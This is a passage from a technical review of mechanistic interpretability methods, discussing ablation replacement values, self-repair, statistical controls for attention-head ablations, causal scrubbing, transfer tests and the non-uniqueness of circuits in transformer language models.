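The same problem affects tests of whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define such a test:

- Granularity: whether the parts are, for example, whole heads, neurons, or the separate query, key and value inputs of each head.
- Component: whether to replace a part's whole output, one connection between two parts, or one complete path from input to output (as in causal scrubbing, a stricter test of circuits).
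- Replacement value: zero, a mean, a resampled activation or noise.
- Token positions: all of them, or only some.
- Direction: whether to destroy the signal in a normal prompt or restore it in a corrupted one.
- Set: whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They applied different combinations to a circuit that earlier researchers had found for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The measure was faithfulness, which compares the circuit with the full model:

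faithfulness = 100% × (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit only) / (the same difference, full model)

The original test gave 87%. Other combinations gave scores ranging from below 0%, where the circuit favoured the wrong name, to above 100%, where it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing single connections instead of whole outputs raised the score. Using resampled activations instead of means lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave a much higher score than calculating one percentage from the mean logit differences.

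A small transformer shows why there is no single correct score. Its weights are known because a compiler produced them from a program that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection matters only because it carries each token's position, which doesn't vary between inputs. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection appears to be part of the circuit, while resampling replaces it with identical information and makes the connection appear unnecessary. Both results are correct, and which one is relevant depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

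Later work starts from the finding that faithfulness scores depend on such choices. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only together with a statement of which activations the experimenter replaced and where the new values came from. Other researchers repeat their main experiments with a second replacement method.

Different replacements sometimes give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples all give a sum that is one too high, so the model has to infer the extra step. The experimenters replaced the outputs of the relevant heads with zeros, with their mean outputs on ordinary addition, and with their outputs on a matching ordinary prompt. In all three cases, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. This agreement is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the replacement value.

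### Self-repair

An ablation can also do less damage than expected because other components compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of a layer's importance for the model's preferred next token. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that token's logit. The total effect is how much the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers respond.

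For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In the paper's examples, an attention layer after the ablated one increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off components at random and might encourage backups, so dropout can't be the cause.

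*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such changes do not require any special response to damage. In the worked example, suppose the logit of +1 in context A is the sum of +2 directly from the head and −1 from a later unit that always opposes the head's signal at half strength. Mean ablation removes the signal, so both contributions become 0. The logit falls by only 1, although the head's direct effect was 2. The later unit appears to have helped because its contribution rose from −1 to 0, but it followed the same rule throughout.

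They tested this idea on four models that had to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different values on a scale λ. The natural value for the prompt is λ = 1, the value from the partner prompt is λ = −1, and the midpoint is λ = 0. They then measured how much each later unit r contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

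Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here ownᵣ is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, and γᵣ is the strength of its coupling to the neurons. The unit passes on the neurons' signal if γᵣ is positive and opposes it if γᵣ is negative.

Of the 81 units examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The model's weights alone also roughly indicated which units would have the strongest couplings. This supports the claim that the couplings exist before any ablation.

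The law has a narrow scope. The main experiment covers one task and one answer token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. They claim a linear relationship only for λ between −1 and 1, and zero ablation often lies outside that range. In the worked example, it corresponds to λ = −4 in context A and λ = 4 in context B.

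Ordinary redundancy can also make an ablation look harmless. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines two heads that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. Early in training, zeroing both heads did much more damage than zeroing either alone. By the end of training, zeroing one of them did nearly as much damage as zeroing both. The heads are in the same layer, so removing one cannot change the other's output, and the early result must reflect overlapping or complementary contributions.

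Backup heads are easier to find after removing the main heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads this way on the IOI task and compares the ranking with one from ablating each head alone. It scores each ranking by AUC, the probability that a true backup ranks above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance. The conditional ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under zero, mean, resampled and random replacements, while the single-head ranking scored between 0.603 and 0.753.

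### What this implies for a head that carries context

Head 13-4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B may write a constant, information about the previous token, and information about the type of chunk. Zeroing its output removes all three, so the loss of any of them could explain why head 14-3 no longer attended more to the matching context than to others in Saanum and colleagues' experiment.

Mean ablation would keep the constant. If head 14-3 still preferred the matching context afterwards, the original result would have come from removing the constant, not from removing information.

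A selective mean like that of Mamidanna and colleagues could also preserve information about the recent tokens. The experimenter would generate many new sequences from the same eight tokens in other orders, and average head 13-4's output over all positions with the same current and previous token. This average retains the constant and the identity of both tokens, but carries no information about which chunk types the original prompt contains. If head 14-3 lost its preference after this replacement, head 13-4 must supply information beyond the identity of those two tokens. Repeating the test with three or four recent tokens fixed would show how far back that information reaches.

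These replacements only remove information. Patching in an activation from another context allows a more specific prediction. In the worked example, giving the later unit the value 3 in context A and 5 in context B raises the loss to 1.313 nats and lowers accuracy to 0%, whereas all the other replacements leave accuracy at 50%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one could replace head 13-4's output with its output from a chunk of another type, taken at a point where the last few tokens are the same. If the output carries the context, head 14-3 should then favor successors from that other type.

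Head 13-4 could matter even if replacing its output has only a small effect, because the other context-matching heads may carry the same information. To check this, one would also have to replace their outputs, first separately and then together with head 13-4's.

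## Which controls make an ablation result informative?

The damage from ablating a head means little without a comparison, whatever value replaces the head's output. Removing any other head in the same layer might do as much harm, or removing this head might hurt performance just as much on a task unrelated to the claim. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied these problems in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In the main task, a minimal test of copying, the prompt listed four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and ranked them by the damage.

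### Zeroing the wrong quantity

The code for an attention layer usually joins the outputs of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix, the output projection W_O, before adding the result to the residual stream:

layer output = W_O (z₁, z₂, …, z₁₂)

Removing head 1 requires zeroing z₁ before this multiplication. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 768 entries at that point, 64 for each head. It still has 768 entries after the multiplication, so code that zeroes the first 64 then runs without an error. But this doesn't isolate head 1, because every entry now mixes contributions from all twelve heads.

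Suppose a layer has two heads that each output a single number, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, and multiplying by W_O gives their sum and their difference, 3 and 1. Setting z₁ to zero before the multiplication correctly removes head 1 and leaves 1 and −1. Zeroing the first entry after the multiplication leaves 0 and 1, which keeps head 1's contribution to the difference and removes head 2's contribution to the sum.

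Huang found this mistake in an existing implementation and compared it with the corrected version. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap. A short test can catch the error by checking that, after the ablation, the input to W_O is zero in the chosen head's entries and unchanged everywhere else.

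### Tasks on which damage cannot show

GPT-2 small got 0% of simple sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. Because of this floor effect, a table of accuracies would make every head look irrelevant to arithmetic.

The model was right 99.5% of the time on the copying task, so a very harmful ablation would still lower its accuracy, but a moderate one might not. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. If an ablation halved that probability to 0.22 and every other word stayed below 0.22, accuracy would not change, but the loss would rise by 0.69 nats.

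Huang therefore measured damage by the fall in log-probability, which equals the rise in loss. This measure can change even when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, but near 0% it is hard to interpret. Even if the model could never add, ablation may lower the probability of a correct sum by making the model give less probability to numbers in general. It is better to choose a task that the model performs well but not perfectly, and to report log-probability as well as accuracy.

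### Choosing heads and testing them on different data

Suppose none of the 144 heads mattered and their measured effects differed only by chance. The five largest effects would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, assuming independent errors, and could appear real in a test on the same prompts. On new prompts, the average effect of those five heads would be close to zero.

Huang guarded against selection bias by choosing the top five heads on 100 prompts and testing them on another 100. All the heads ranked nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Selection probably inflated the effects very little, though Huang did not measure by how much.

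An ablation effect found on the data used to settle a study's design may not recur on the final test data. This happened in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of how models explain their own answers. Eftekharizadeh added to multiple-choice questions a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the explanation depended on an internal representation of the expert's choice. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, erasing that representation had an effect of 0.0018 on the data used to settle the design, where 1 would equal the effect of changing the sentence itself. The 95% interval excluded zero. On the final test data, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

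Held-out prompts only protect against results that depend on the particular prompts chosen. Both halves of Huang's data came from the same template, so a head that responds to something in the template, such as the full stop, would do equally well on both.

### A thousand random sets

On the held-out prompts, zeroing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their mean effect was 0.029 nats, and none reached 0.412.

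A Monte Carlo test turns this comparison into a p-value. If B is the number of random sets and k is the number that did at least as much damage as the chosen heads, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If the chosen set were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 sets, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). With 1,000 draws and k = 0, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, which is the lowest possible value however large the damage. A report therefore has to give the effect size and the spread of the controls alongside the p-value. Here, 90% of the random sets had effects between −0.033 and 0.113 nats.

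Comparing an ablation with removals of randomly selected heads requires at least 19 random selections for p to reach 0.05. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares removing heads that respond to a problem's content, or to its abstract form, with removing five random selections of the same number of heads, and repeats this for each number of heads removed. Five selections are enough for a rough estimate of the average damage, but the p-value can't be below 1/6.

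The result of 0.001 is also weaker than it looks, because Huang chose the five heads because ablating them did the most damage on the first half of the prompts. If ablating them also does the most damage on the second half, none of the other sets of five heads in the model, of which there are about 481 million, can match them. Any model whose heads differ reliably in importance would therefore pass. The test shows that the damage is repeatable, but not that the heads have anything to do with copying.

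Three of the five heads are in the first layer, which is too early for an induction head. Huang does not claim that the five heads compute induction.

The same test is more informative when the experimenter picks the heads for some other reason, such as a high probe score. The experimenter could also use a ranking that involves no ablation. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) rank heads by how far their output departs from what the model's average attention between pairs of tokens would predict. Heads already known to take part in in-context learning cluster near the top.

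Huang's 0.412 nats is an average over five separate ablations, and the control values come from the same 144 single-head measurements. Drawing 1,000 control sets therefore takes almost no extra compute, but the average doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together, which could do much more harm if some of them compensate for each other's loss. Testing joint removal requires running the model again for every control set.

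### Matching the layer and the size of the disturbance

Heads in some layers matter more than others for almost any task, so a random set from the whole model is often too weak a comparison. A layer-matched set has the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. Huang drew 1,000 of these without reusing any chosen head. Their mean effect was 0.051 nats, and again none reached 0.412, so the layers the five heads are in do not explain their importance.

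Layer matching limits what a test of a single head can show. Head 13-4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B shares its layer with only 11 other heads, so even if ablating it does more damage than ablating any of them, the lowest meaningful p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. Sampling those 11 heads a thousand times would lower the calculated p-value to 0.001 without adding any evidence. Huang's set of five heads does not have this problem, because it can be compared with more than 10,000 layer-matched sets.

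Two heads in the same layer can write vectors of very different lengths, and removing the longer vector changes the residual stream more, whatever it represents. To rule out size as the explanation for an ablation's effect, the experimenter measures how far the ablation moves the residual vector and compares its effect with that of control ablations that move the vector equally far.

One of Eftekharizadeh's results shows why we have to measure how much each intervention changes the activation. The experiment replaced an activation's component along a chosen direction with its value under a different cue. In Llama-3.2-1B, the result passed every statistical test fixed in advance. All the directions had length 1, but the replacement changed the activation nearly three times as much along the cue direction as along one kind of control direction, and about twelve times as much as along the other.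 The larger change could explain the larger effect, so Eftekharizadeh does not treat the result as clean evidence that the explanation used the cue.

### A task that should survive

Ablating other heads as a control can show that the chosen heads are unusually important, but not what they are important for. Testing that requires a second task on which the model should still perform well after the chosen heads are ablated.

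Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five chosen heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets, but 77 of the 1,000 random sets had at least as large a difference as the chosen heads (p = 0.078). In the one larger run Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, although the damage to copying still exceeded both kinds of control. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats with p = 0.001, so the failure to find specificity may be limited to GPT-2 small.

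The numbers also imply that removing the chosen heads worsened performance on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats in the first run, two thirds of the effect on copying. This is hard to interpret because the model scores 0% on arithmetic. A fairer second task would be one the model can do, with prompts of similar length and format.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies the idea more widely, to six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, two automated methods chose a circuit of heads and whole MLP blocks. Zeroing these circuits did more damage on held-out prompts than zeroing random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. The extra damage averaged 56% of the original accuracy under one method and 11% under the other. The paper then calculates a specificity gap:

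gap for task A = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

The circuits passed the matched control, but removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much harm as removing the task's own circuit. The gap averaged 0.7 percentage points under the first method and 5.4 under the second. Mean ablation gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

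Part of the reason may be a floor effect. If removing either circuit leaves a model unable to do the task, the gap is close to zero whatever the circuits contain. Another test in the paper is less exposed to this problem because it removes only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing these components usually harmed other tasks as much as the circuit's own task, or did little harm at all. Addition was the exception. When the components specific to its circuit were removed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

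The low gaps apply less directly to claims about attention heads, because MLP blocks make up much of these circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific, with much larger gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they were less stable across prompts. Under the first method, a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for one prompt belonged to the task's common circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks.

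### A direction fitted to shuffled labels

Some experiments remove a direction from the activations instead of a whole head. The experimenter fits a direction v that predicts the variable of interest, and then subtracts the part of each activation h that lies along it:

new h = h − (h · v) v

A random direction is a weak control because the fitting procedure tends to find directions along which activations vary widely, and removing any of those may affect the output. A shuffled-label control repeats the procedure after scrambling the labels, so the direction comes from the same activations and method but should no longer predict the variable.

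In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction fitted to the expert's choice predicted held-out activations very well. Erasing it shifted the first word of the explanation by 0.0028, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice. This effect was larger than that of erasing a random direction drawn to match the spread of the activations. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that this share must be reliably below 50%, so the result failed the test.

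The shuffled direction may still contain information about the variable, though, because it is a weighted sum of real differences between prompts that name different options. These differences consist largely of information about the options, which could account for some of the 61% to 76%. Eftekharizadeh also notes that scrambling changes which pairs of options the fit compares, and concludes only that use of the cue was "not established". We learn a lot when a true direction beats this control, but the variable may still matter when it doesn't.

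### When training adds induction heads

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether training a model to copy makes copying heads more important to it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, with or without added snippets of random tokens. In a forward snippet, a span of 20 tokens appeared twice in the same order. Other versions reversed the second span or mixed forward and reversed snippets. The method, called Bi-Induct, initially placed a snippet before half of the natural passages and steadily reduced this share to zero over training. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

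In the two smaller model sizes, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the best snippet-trained version, although Sabry and Belz write that the method reliably increases induction activity. The snippets did not consistently improve learning from examples. Averages over 14 standard benchmarks were about the same. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word after ten examples, the largest natural-text model scored 20.0% and the snippet-trained ones about 15%.

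They then zeroed the most induction-like head in every layer, before the output projection, and compared this with zeroing one random head per layer. The table shows results on the 19 simple tasks, with each change given as a percentage of the intact model's score. The last column is the third column minus the fourth.

| Model and training | Intact accuracy | Without induction heads | Without random heads | Difference |
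|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B, natural text | 5.3% | −22.6% | +17.0% | −39.6 |
| 0.13B, forward snippets | 4.1% | −4.9% | +7.3% | −12.2 |
| 0.5B, natural text | 9.6% | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.4 |
| 0.5B, forward snippets | 7.8% | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.1 |
| 1B, natural text | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% | −15.5 |
| 1B, forward snippets | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% | −11.9 |

At every model size, removing the induction heads caused the largest relative drop in the model trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz conclude that such training makes the model rely on a few necessary heads, while the snippets create redundant ones.

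The controls make this conclusion less certain. At 0.5 billion parameters, the order reverses once we subtract the effect of removing random heads. At 0.13 billion, accuracy is so low that the 22.6% drop is only 1.2 percentage points, and removing random heads raised accuracy by 0.9 points, which suggests a lot of noise. The evidence is strongest at 1 billion parameters, where the natural-text model lost 3.9 points. But that model also had a lower perplexity on ordinary text than the others, 14.1 compared with 14.9. The snippets replaced some natural text in training, which may have weakened in-context learning for reasons unrelated to how it is distributed across the induction heads.

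The ablation also removed heads that weren't induction heads. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, it zeroed one head in each of 30 layers, and only 7 of those 30 heads had a positive induction score.

### A control set for context-tracking heads

Suppose the claim is that certain heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B pass information to later induction heads about which type of chunk the model is reading. The experimenter would choose the heads by probe score on one set of second-order sequences, then test them on new sequences with new tokens and new orders. To ablate a head, the experimenter would replace its output, before the output projection, with the selective average proposed earlier for head 13-4.

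Damage should be measured by the rise in loss on the third to eighth tokens of each chunk, where the context is usually identifiable. It should also be measured by the fall in the share of an adaptive induction head's successor attention that goes to the matching context. Both the candidates and the controls should come from layers before that head.

| Control | Specification | What it would mean if the control matched the main result |
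|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 1,000 sets with as many heads as the candidate set, removed jointly | Removing that many heads is enough to disturb the choice |
| Layer-matched heads | 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer, excluding the candidates | The layers matter, not the particular heads |
| Equal disturbance | The layer-matched sets again, with each change scaled to move the residual vector as far as the candidates do | Any change of that size disturbs the choice |
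| Surviving task | Sequences that repeat a single chunk, with the same replacement in the same heads | The heads help to find successors in general |
| Shuffled labels | Removal of the direction that separates "same" from "different" chunks, compared with 1,000 directions fitted to shuffled labels | The effect comes from the fitting method, not from the match between chunks |

The surviving task is demanding because it needs the same attention to earlier successors but no choice among them. The model will probably be close to its ceiling on a single repeated chunk, so loss matters more there than accuracy. The experimenter should also choose the measures and the number of draws before seeing the test sequences, and repeat the test once on a larger sample.

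A test of head 13-4 alone can compare it with every head in layers 0 to 13 instead of a random sample. There are 168 of these heads, including 13-4, and all of them can affect head 14-3. One could ablate each separately, with changes of equal size, and rank the heads by how much the ablation reduces 14-3's preference for the matching context while leaving its total attention to successors intact. If 13-4 ranked first, p would be 1/168, or about 0.006.

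## Does passing these tests show that a circuit is the explanation?

An ablation that does more damage than its matched controls shows that a model relies on the ablated heads, but not that those heads explain the behaviour. For example, suppose that heads P and Q both send a later layer a signal about which context applies. If either signal is enough, removing only one head changes nothing, although removing both makes the model fail. If the later layer needs both signals, removing either head makes the model fail, although neither head is sufficient alone.

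Activation patching can distinguish these arrangements because it works in two directions. Noising runs the model on a normal prompt but replaces one component's activation with its activation from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the relevant information. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but restores one component's normal activation.

| The later layer needs | Noising P alone | Denoising P alone | P is |
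|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal | Prediction stays right | Prediction becomes right | Sufficient but not necessary |
| Both signals | Prediction fails | Prediction stays wrong | Necessary but not sufficient |

A researcher who used only noising would miss both heads in the first arrangement, and one who used only denoising would miss both in the second.

Patching in either direction misses a component whose activation is the same on both prompts, as the earlier example of a token-position signal showed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Patching between prompts that differ only in their latent context could likewise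 miss the heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) identified the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and proposed three criteria for judging a whole circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(S) the average performance when only the components in S keep their normal activations.

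- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the other components such that F(C without K) changes a lot when v goes too.

Suppose either P or Q is enough for the model to succeed, and let F be 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. A circuit C that contains only P is faithful, since F(C) = 1. But it is incomplete, because removing P lowers the circuit's score to 0, while the full model still scores 1 because it has Q. Adding Q makes the circuit complete. Q also passes the minimality test, because once P has been removed, removing Q lowers the score from 1 to 0.

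Full completeness tests are rarely practical because the number of subsets doubles with every component. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues tested a sample of them. Later studies often use simpler measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures necessity by the accuracy that remains after removing the whole circuit, and minimality by the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains. Removal reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the paper's 75 circuits. This rules out a complete backup outside those 69 circuits, but they may still be missing parts that work together with them.

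A circuit can also meet all of these criteria even if the researcher is wrong about what its components do. The criteria concern which components matter, but an explanation must also include what information each one carries.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests claims about that information. According to Gao and colleagues, it has two requirements. If an explanation treats two activations of a component as equivalent, swapping them must not harm performance. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the model must still work when that component's activation is replaced with its activation on any other input.

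Suppose someone claims that a head's output indicates only whether a prompt comes from context A or B. An experimenter could replace the head's output on one prompt from context A with its output on another prompt from context A that has different recent tokens. If the prediction gets worse, the model was using something else in that output, perhaps the tokens themselves.

Gao and colleagues designed models in which such explanations should be unusually easy to find. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. Only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well on each of 20 simple tasks with everything else fixed at its mean activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining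 loss. Ablating them severely damaged performance, so the circuits were both necessary and sufficient under mean ablation.

One circuit, with only nine connections, matches a string's closing quotation mark to its opening one. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quote, and another has a positive value for double quotes and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the current position.

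Even so, Gao and colleagues write that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". To test the first requirement, they restricted each part of a circuit to two possible values. The circuits still worked for some tasks, but not all. In early experiments on the second requirement, the circuits held up much worse when irrelevant parts were replaced with values drawn from the pretraining data than when they were replaced with means.

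Gao and colleagues argue that the weaker test is still useful, because unusual activations should lower a circuit's score much more often than they raise it. That is a reasonable safeguard against inflated scores. But a mean can also supply a constant that the circuit needs and the explanation omits, as the earlier comparison of replacement values showed. Gao and colleagues think that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

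### Moving a head's output into another prompt

A transfer test makes a swap that should change the answer in a specific way, whereas causal scrubbing mostly checks that a permitted swap changes nothing. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether heads that had passed three common tests would also pass a transfer test. The single-author preprint covers instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

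1. Necessity: Quirke zeroed each head and looked for sets of up to five whose removal damaged one type of prompt more than the others. The search found a cleanly selective set in 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type, which included a factual-recall control.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier identified the type of prompt from the selected heads' outputs with an accuracy of 76% to 93%.
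3. Repair: after zeroing a head, Quirke restored its normal output at either the prompt positions or the answer positions, to see when the model needed it.
4. Transfer: Quirke copied a head's output from a prompt that required one operation into a matching prompt that required another. If the output specifies the operation, the model should now favour the answer that the donor's operation would give.

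The results for clock-time prompts in Qwen looked promising. Zeroing the five selected heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other type of prompt. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%.

Copying that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. As a control, copying the head's output from another subtraction prompt raised that log-probability by 1.338 nats, so the increase did not depend on the donor prompt's operation. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

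Quirke's main table lists eight heads or sets of heads that the model needed while reading the prompt, but none transferred its operation. In five cases, the log-probability of the donor's answer barely changed (−0.21 to +0.001 nats). In the other three, the controls also changed the scores. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and the head results are point estimates without confidence intervals.

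These failures count against the claim that a head's output signals to later layers which operation to perform, because such a signal should have its effect wherever those layers receive it. The head may still contribute to the choice, though. Other heads still carry the recipient prompt's request for subtraction, and they may outweigh a single altered output. The leading clock-time head is also in the first layer, where it can only combine information about individual tokens, so it was unlikely to hold a completed choice of operation.

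Quirke checked whether the method could detect a transferable signal. In Qwen, an average direction computed from worked examples raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task. It failed completely when the prompt explicitly instructed the model to do the opposite. In small transformers trained on addition and subtraction, only one of three training runs produced a compact signal for the operation. In that run, the intervention raised the rate at which the model followed the inserted operation from 4% to 94%, while the strongest control reached 33%. The method can therefore detect some signals, but Quirke found no comparable success for attention heads that had to override an explicit request in a large model. Quirke therefore does not conclude that such signals are absent.

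### The same test for a latent context

A latent context suits a transfer test better in one respect, because the prompt contains no explicit instruction for the patch to override. Suppose the recipient prompt contains many A chunks, which read `a p q r`, and many B chunks, which read `b p q m`. It ends partway through an A chunk, after `a p q`, so the model should predict `r`. The donor prompt is the same except that its B chunks read `b p q n` and it ends after `b p q`.

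The experimenter then replaces the outputs of the context-matching heads at the last three positions of the recipient with their outputs from the donor.

| What the outputs contribute | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the choice | r |
| The donor's next token | n |
| The donor's context | m |

The third prediction is the most informative because m never follows b p q in the donor. The model can predict m only by using the inserted signal to find the B chunks in the recipient.

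Quirke's results suggest two controls. Substituting outputs from another A chunk should leave the prediction at r. Replacing the whole residual vectors at those three positions, just before the layers where the induction heads choose a successor, should change it to m. If this second replacement has no effect, the test is not sensitive enough to count a failure as evidence against the heads. As with ablation, the experimenter should alter the context-matching heads both separately and together.

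A head that supplied only the token b would also pass this test, because b alone distinguishes the two types of chunk. The earlier design without useful token overlap avoids this problem. In that design, u v x should continue with y and v u x with t, so moving the context signal from a prompt ending in v u x to one ending in u v x should shift the prediction from y to t, if the model has learned the contexts.

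### Why there may be more than one valid circuit

Even if an explanation has passed every test so far, other explanations might pass them too. In statistics, an explanation is non-identifiable if the available kind of evidence cannot single it out, however much data one collects. For example, suppose a network returns "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. It could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or it could check whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first. Both methods give the same answer for all four combinations of inputs, so the network's outputs alone can't show which one it uses.

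Looking inside the network doesn't always narrow the explanations to one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on such logical functions and exhaustively enumerated the possible explanations. They tried both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network.

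Researchers can't enumerate every possible circuit in a language model, but they can repeat the search for a circuit and compare the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. Automated methods usually score each connection by how much the output changes when they replace the connection's value with its value from a corrupted prompt. They then average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

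In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was typically about half the average score. Under a faster approximation that many studies use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A small change in the data can therefore move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by repeating the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. For two circuits of equal size, this means that each shares about 72% of its connections with the other. The average was about 0.79 when they drew new datasets and about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

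Changing the search method had larger effects. In one Llama model, seven versions of the method each produced a circuit for the same task, choosing a year later than a given one. Some of these circuits had less than 10% overlap with the most typical one, even though six of the seven differed from the full model's answer similarly often, on about a fifth of prompts.

Many of the circuits in the study were less accurate than that. Those from the resampled datasets differed from the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so some of the disagreement between them may come from the search failing to find a good circuit. Méloux and colleagues similarly point out that one would expect instability if several circuits were equally valid, but that noise and small samples can also cause it and are easier to fix.

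### Different connections, same computation?

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether circuits with different connections perform different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task in which the model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and then the five words again, and has to continue with the sixth. The researchers ran the task on five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixture. An automated search then removed connections as long as the output barely changed.

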